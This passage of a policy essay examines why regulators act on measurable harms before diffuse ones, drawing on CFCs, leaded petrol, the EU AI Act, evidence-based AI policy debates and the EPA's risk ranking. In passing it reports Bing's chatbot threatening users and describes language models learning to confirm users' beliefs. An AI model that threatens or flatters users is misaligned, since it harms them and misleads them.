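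No authority appears to have fined anyone for social scoring or manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Act's first enforcement test came only in October 2026 and concerned incidents at AI laboratories. There may be no fines because the bans deter companies, because nobody was doing what they prohibit, or because regulators can't prove a case. Most likely nobody was doing social scoring, while manipulation is probably too hard to prove, given how much a regulator has to show.

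### What predicts speed?

The table compares the cases on measurability and on the four alternative explanations.

| Case | Harm measured by then | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Existing legal category | Children as recognised victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC aerosols, banned in the US in 1978 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| CFCs in general, treaty in 1987 | Yes, with the cause unconfirmed | Yes | Within reach | Yes | No |
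| Leaded petrol, no federal limit until 1973 | Exposure yes, injury disputed | Yes | Not for refiners | No | Not yet |
| Australia's age limit, passed in 2024 | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on social scoring, in force in 2025 | No | Hardly any | Nothing to replace | Partly | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI, in force in 2025 | In experiments | No | Not needed | Partly | No |

Having few producers doesn't by itself explain much about when a harm is regulated. Ethyl was for decades the only seller of the lead additive, which made it easier for the company to pay for the science and harder for others to challenge it. In Wilson's terms, concentrated costs give an industry a reason to fight. DuPont stopped fighting over CFCs when it could expect to sell the replacements, while Ethyl depended on a single product and had no replacement to sell.

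Sympathetic victims make early regulation more likely, as the DSA cases on minors also suggest, but only if people know who the victims are. Leaded petrol harmed children most, but this didn't speed up regulation for half a century because nobody had measured the harm to them. Existing legal categories also have a secondary effect. The Surgeon General had no power to ban a fuel in 1925, whereas Australian ministers could point to a familiar kind of age limit.

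In these six cases, the burden of compliance is the best single predictor of how early a harm was regulated. The aerosol ban required manufacturers to switch to a propellant that was already available, and the social scoring ban required almost nobody to change anything. Removing lead from petrol, by contrast, meant rebuilding refineries. Election-deepfake laws cost the affected companies very little, and legislators passed them quickly too. Australia's age limit was easy to pass, but checking ages properly would inconvenience millions of adults, and enforcement has stalled.

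Measurement seems to matter more when a rule is expensive, apparently because its supporters need a number to weigh against the cost. Governments restricted CFC sprays on the basis of a hypothesis, but the treaty that also covered refrigerators came after the Antarctic ozone readings. The EPA began reducing lead in gasoline while the science was still disputed, and made its deepest cut after the blood survey and a calculation of the benefits.

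These cases can't prove that, because they were chosen for breaking the usual pattern. They can refute the claim that measurable harms are always regulated first, but they can't show how often exceptions occur. Six cases with five explanations would also fit several other theories. A fairer test would cover every product restriction that one legislature considered over about twenty years, recording the estimated cost of each and what harms had been measured at the time.

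The cost explanation makes testable predictions about AI. It implies that legislators will be fairly quick to require voice-cloning companies to check a speaker's consent, since a few firms could do it with modest changes. It also implies that they will be much slower to limit how agreeable or absorbing a chatbot may be, because those qualities affect how often people come back to it, and its maker will ask for proof of harm.

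## Is it a mistake to act on measurable harms first?

It is reasonable to ask for proof of harm before restricting something that millions of people enjoy. It also suits the company that sells the product, which often holds the data that could supply the proof. The dispute over whether governments regulate harms in the right order is largely about whether the company or the public should bear the risk while the harm is uncertain.

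### The case for the present order

A rule against a harm that turns out not to exist still costs money and may take away something useful. It also tends to survive, because officials have jobs administering it and firms that have already paid to comply don't mind if newcomers must pay too. Asking for good evidence first keeps such mistakes rare. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues defend this principle in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) and add that policy should also help to produce the evidence. In 2024, several of them wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

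People can also check whether a rule works when the harm it targets can be counted. When Britain made banks refund victims of transfer scams, anyone could compare the share of losses returned before and after. A small gain in public trust would be hard to detect even with very large surveys, and a scandal or recession could outweigh it. Companies could pay to comply with a rule meant to produce that gain for twenty years without anyone knowing it had failed.

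Alarm about a vague harm can also lead to restrictions on speech. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, publishers adopted a code that drove out most crime and horror comics, and Britain banned the sale of horror comics to children in 1955. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated what children told him.

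Governments can use diffuse social harms as a pretext, too. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), compares how the EU, the United States and China deal with AI systems that influence people. Only China has extensive powers against content that is lawful but socially harmful, and the Board describes one result as "institutionalised state manipulation". The Board wants the EU to do more about societal risks, so it had little reason to exaggerate this danger.

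There is also a moral argument. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, Sharon Brightwell's $15,000 loss has a stronger claim on a government's attention than a dollar's worth of nuisance for every adult in the country.

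The moral argument is much weaker when a diffuse harm damages something that protects people from serious losses. Citizens who lose fair elections, for example, may later lose far more, whereas a viewer who misses fifteen minutes of football loses only that.

### Harms that developers don't pay for

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that markets are unlikely to deal with large-scale harms to society. Companies that build AI systems don't bear the cost of diffuse harm, so they have little incentive to install safeguards against it, and competition pushes them to release the most capable system they can. If Kolt is right, a rule against a diffuse harm could do more good than an equally strict rule against a measurable one, because a company whose product injures a particular person may already face a lawsuit.

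Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms don't fit this argument well. Victims could count their losses, but Meta didn't pay for most of them. Legislators should therefore check whether a company pays for the damage it causes, because they can't infer this from how easy the damage is to count.

Kommerskollegium is concerned with harm that builds up from lawful products. It argues that one recommendation does no damage, but a million that push people in the same direction might. Its example is "SkinnyTok", a trend of videos promoting extreme thinness. A user who pauses on one such video gets more of them, and sees medical advice and videos about recovery less often, even if no single video breaks a rule. Product safety law focuses on concrete injuries, platform law focuses on illegal content, and no authority is responsible for slow damage to society. Kommerskollegium compares this with the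 EU's early chemicals laws, which dealt with substances one at a time and missed the effect of widespread exposure to many of them.

This gap is narrower than the Board suggested in April 2026. The European Commission had already issued a preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design that February. In November it issued another on TikTok's rabbit holes, which are almost exactly the effect the Board described, so the DSA can cover some of these harms.

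The Board also has less evidence than its argument needs. It concedes that researchers still dispute the size of filter bubbles, but says large experiments have settled that algorithms affect behaviour, and that the only open question is whether the effects are large and lasting enough to matter. That question decides whether a rule is worth having. In one experiment the Board cites, Facebook messages raised voter turnout, which most people would call a benefit. In another, Facebook changed the emotional tone of nearly 690,000 users' feeds, and the words those users then posted shifted by about 0.02 standard deviations at most. The Board itself wants any new measure to rest on an assessment that its effects can be "monitored, measured and verified", which brings back the test that diffuse harms usually fail.

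Smuha's argument doesn't depend on the size of such effects. She points out that EU law mostly relies on individuals to challenge violations of their own rights, even when the damage falls on society as a whole. Environmental law no longer does, because legislators decided that a clean environment was too important to depend on an individual being able and willing to sue. If she is right, a shortage of court cases about societal harm is weak evidence that little of it exists.

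### Asking for evidence can prevent it

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on its causes. Researchers can easily test whether a model openly states a prejudice, and developers can train it not to, but subtler associations remain. A run of successes can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

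Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". These cases are a fair warning, but they come from debates in which the suspected harm proved real. A list of false alarms, such as the one over comic books, would support the opposite lesson. We can't tell from either list how often a demand for more evidence delays a justified rule.

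They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, one of them a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. The authors later acknowledged in a note that some affiliations were missing. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

The most useful idea in the paper is the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, independent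 risk assessments, reports on a model's effects after release and protection for whistleblowers.

This is close to the position of Bommasani and colleagues, who think policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary of their article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The two camps still disagree about what a government should do if scientists never reach a consensus.

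California has moved in roughly this direction. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

Process rules can be more contentious than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the burden of registering large models "practically negligible". That is plausible for a register, but Australia's misinformation bill also consisted largely of process duties, such as publishing risk assessments, and it failed partly because opponents expected platforms to protect themselves by deleting lawful posts. Companies can also do the paperwork badly, as X did when it filed three annual risk reports that never mentioned Grok. To discourage this, Casper and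 colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a careless assessment could count against it.

### Acting now or waiting for a study

A simple calculation can help officials decide whether to wait. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a chatbot feature does 100 units of damage a year, and a 70% chance that it does none. A rule would cost 10 units a year, halve any damage and last ten years.

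If the harm is real, the rule prevents 50 units of it a year. The probability that it is real is 0.3, so the expected benefit is 0.3 × 50 = 15 units a year. After subtracting the rule's cost of 10 units a year, acting now is worth 5 units a year, or 50 over ten years.

Now suppose that officials first spend a year on a study that is certain to show whether the harm is real. The study has a 30% chance of confirming the harm, in which case the rule gains 50 − 10 = 40 units a year for the nine remaining years, or 360. Otherwise officials drop the idea and lose nothing. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 360 = 108, more than twice as much as acting now, because it has a 70% chance of preventing a useless rule.

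But studies of diffuse harms are often inconclusive. If a study has a probability q of settling the question, and officials do nothing when it fails to, waiting is worth 108q, which is less than 50 when q is below about 46%.

Officials could instead adopt the rule after an inconclusive study. The rule would then be worth 5 units a year for nine years, or 45 in total, and waiting would be better than acting now as long as q was above about 8%. The danger in waiting therefore depends mostly on what officials do after an inconclusive study. A legislature could address this in advance by writing a law that takes effect on a fixed date unless the study clears the feature.

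Officials can also act and study at the same time, then repeal the rule if the study finds no harm. If the study is certain to settle the matter, this is worth 113 units, with 5 in the first year and 108 afterwards. The small advantage over waiting disappears if the rule is expensive to set up. For example, if companies must first build new software, acting now means paying for it even if the study finds no harm. Waiting is better once the software costs more than about 7 units, which is less than the rule costs to run for a year. The figure of 113 also depends on politicians actually repealing a useless rule.

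Lasting damage strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose a share of each year's damage recurs in every later year of the ten-year period, as it might if people who lost trust in elections never fully regained it. Acting now would then prevent a year of damage that a later rule can't undo. The last column of the table assumes that officials do nothing if the study fails.

| Share of each year's damage that recurs | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for a study certain to settle it | Chance of settling it above which waiting wins |
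|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 108 | 46% |
| 20% | 185 | 216 | 86% |
| 50% | 388 | 378 | Waiting never wins |
| 100% | 725 | 648 | Waiting never wins |

If at least about 43% of the damage recurs, acting now is better than waiting for even a perfect study. The case for waiting is stronger when the rule itself is irreversible. For example, a law that gives officials power over lawful speech may later be used by a government that its sponsors would never have trusted with that power.

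Kolt proposes that regulators give more weight to worst-case outcomes, because conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss improbable or unquantifiable risks. If the original example also included a 1% chance that the feature does 5,000 units of damage a year, the expected gain from the rule would rise from 5 units a year to 30. With a 0.1% chance, it would rise only to 7.5, and nobody could tell 1% from 0.1% for an event that has never happened. Opponents of the rule can make the same kind of argument. A 1% chance that a future government would use the rule for censorship, doing 5,000 units of damage a year, would turn the gain of 30 into a loss of 20.

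The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate it. A milder version of this objection applies to the 30% in the example. Two sensible officials could easily estimate 30% and 15%, and at 15% acting now would lose 25 units instead of gaining 50. They might still agree on whether the damage would last and whether they could repeal the rule, and the example suggests that those judgements matter as much as the probability.

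### Ranking every problem at once

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might tackle, which led to EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis office, explains in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that the staff divided pollution into 31 problems. Over about nine months, four groups ranked these problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. The groups each considered one type of risk: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, or losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility.

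The agency's data on hazardous air pollutants were worse than its staff had expected. They had good information on about 30 chemicals and little or none on hundreds or even thousands of others. The 30 might have been the most harmful, since the agency might have studied those first, or they might have been a small part of the problem. The staff had to judge which was more likely, as does anyone who tries to estimate all AI harm from recorded incidents.

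| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | EPA's effort | Public concern in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |

Overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates of risk. An advisory board of outside experts reached much the same conclusion in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), though it declined to rank the risks to human health. *Environmental Protection* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, predicted that the mismatch would be expensive. It cited projections that the annual cost of cleaning up abandoned waste sites would rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000.

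The neglected problems included both diffuse and measurable harms. Global warming was very diffuse, but indoor radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, can be measured with a cheap detector. Radon seeps naturally out of the ground, so there was no polluter to blame, whereas waste sites often had a company to blame and had neighbours who could demand a clean-up. The EPA's record therefore supports the explanations based on organised interests and visible events better than the claim that regulators prefer harms they can measure.

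Measurement did shape priorities inside the agency, though. EPA staff could calculate a new rule's cost per cancer case avoided, but they had no comparable measure for a damaged estuary. Morgenstern reports that some observers thought this had led the agency to neglect ecological quality. Established programmes could also use years of accumulated data to justify more spending, while the lack of data on emerging problems made spending on them harder to justify.

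The ranking doesn't prove that the EPA's priorities were wrong. The staff didn't consider the cost of reducing each risk, so spending on a high-ranking problem might have been a poor use of money. Industrial water pollution may have looked minor because the agency had already worked hard on it. The staff also left out things that people reasonably care about, such as whether a risk is voluntary or fairly shared. A family living beside a leaking dump, for example, didn't choose that risk. A lawyer for a House committee told GAO's symposium that Congress has to respond to public perceptions of what is serious.

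According to a law website at Louisiana State University, people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test used the study as "a cudgel". If officials ranked AI harms the same way, opponents of regulation would probably quote the low scores. The ranking would still be cheap and informative, especially if officials also estimated the cost of reducing each harm and recorded what the public considers unfair.

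### Remedies that don't need a victim

Smuha's remedies would let public authorities and citizens act on societal harm without waiting for an injured person to sue. Under her proposal, a city that wanted an AI system to help decide welfare claims would first publish an assessment of the system's likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and residents could comment before the city bought it. This works best when a public body makes a single, identifiable decision. The public has no comparable moment to step in when a company adjusts its chatbot every few weeks, though Smuha would explore extending such rights to private services, such as social media, that have become part of public life.

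She also wants an agency to monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. She accepts that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests dividing the concept into more concrete parts, as some international indices do. Such an index can show that a country's courts have become less independent but not how much AI contributed, so the agency would also need experiments and data from companies.

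Smuha's third proposal is a set of procedural rights. Anyone could ask for information about an AI system that a public authority uses, comment on plans for a new one, and challenge a decision that broke the required procedure, without having to show personal harm. California once let uninjured people sue businesses on the public's behalf, and some lawyers abused the power. Her proposal is less open to such abuse because it would mainly apply to public authorities. People could still use these rights to obstruct useful projects, as opponents of housing and wind farms have done with environmental reviews.

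Smuha criticised the first draft of the EU's AI Act for giving citizens no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of its rules complain, but most of the effects that worry Kommerskollegium come from lawful products.

The Board would prefer regulators to use existing laws more fully, with proportionate access to companies' data and system settings. Access would probably reveal more about social media feeds than about chatbots. A feed's designers choose an explicit goal, such as watch time or clicks, which an auditor can look up. A language model learns partly from people's ratings of its answers, so it can learn to confirm users' beliefs even if nobody set that as a goal. An auditor would have to test the model or read samples of conversations, many of them private. The data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal came from a quiz app that an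 academic had built, so access rules need strict limits on who can copy what.

The earlier example gives a rough value for better data. If officials would adopt the rule even after an inconclusive study, the outcome is worth 108 units when the study settles the question and 45 when it doesn't. Raising the chance of settling it from 20% to 60% would therefore add about 25 units, as much as the rule costs to run for two and a half years.

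Some other measures are useful whether or not the suspected harm is real, and they don't require officials to decide which speech is true. If a country votes on paper and checks a random sample of ballots by hand, officials can show doubters how they reached the result, whatever caused the doubt. Banks can delay unusual transfers long enough for customers to check with a relative. Marks on AI-generated files help people check where an image came from. These measures avoid most of the objections that courts raised to election-deepfake laws, although a compulsory label as large as the one California required can still burden speech.

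Public education is harder to get right. Müller's listeners have become worse at recognising genuine voices, and lessons in spotting fakes could make them even more suspicious. It would be safer to teach people how to confirm what is real, for instance by ringing back on a known number. Kommerskollegium wants consumer education to be a priority, but it also describes influence that works gradually and often without the user's awareness, and education can't do much about changes people don't notice.

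### When the measure becomes the target

All of these remedies except the voting and banking ones rely on proxy measures, and companies will try to improve their scores. Kolt cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a number stops being a reliable guide once people are rewarded for improving it. For example, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides are easy to measure, so Goodhart's law is a problem for countable harms too, but an outsider with the right equipment could expose the cheating, and nobody has equivalent equipment for measuring trust.

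Regulators can also measure their activity instead of its effects. According to GAO, the EPA generally judged its own effectiveness by activities such as the number of regulations it issued, partly because it couldn't afford to monitor the environment fully. An AI regulator would repeat this mistake if it reported the number of risk assessments it had received as a measure of its effectiveness.

A company can improve a score without lying or making its users any safer. Suppose a chatbot's maker must publish the share of conversations with distressed users that the chatbot mishandles. The company flags 1,000 such conversations, of which 200 were mishandled, a rate of 20%. If it then narrows its definition of distress and drops the 200 most ambiguous conversations, 90 of which were mishandled, the published rate falls to 110 out of 800, or about 14%.

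Safety tests for AI models can mislead in a similar way. Casper and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could raise its score by building a more capable model.

Regulators can make a measure harder to distort by having outsiders define it, draw the sample and change the test from time to time. They could also keep the figures they use for learning separate from those they use for punishment, since a company gains less by distorting a number that can't lead to a fine. In American aviation, NASA runs a similar system that gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. The drawback is that a regulator would sometimes hold evidence of harm that it had promised not to use.
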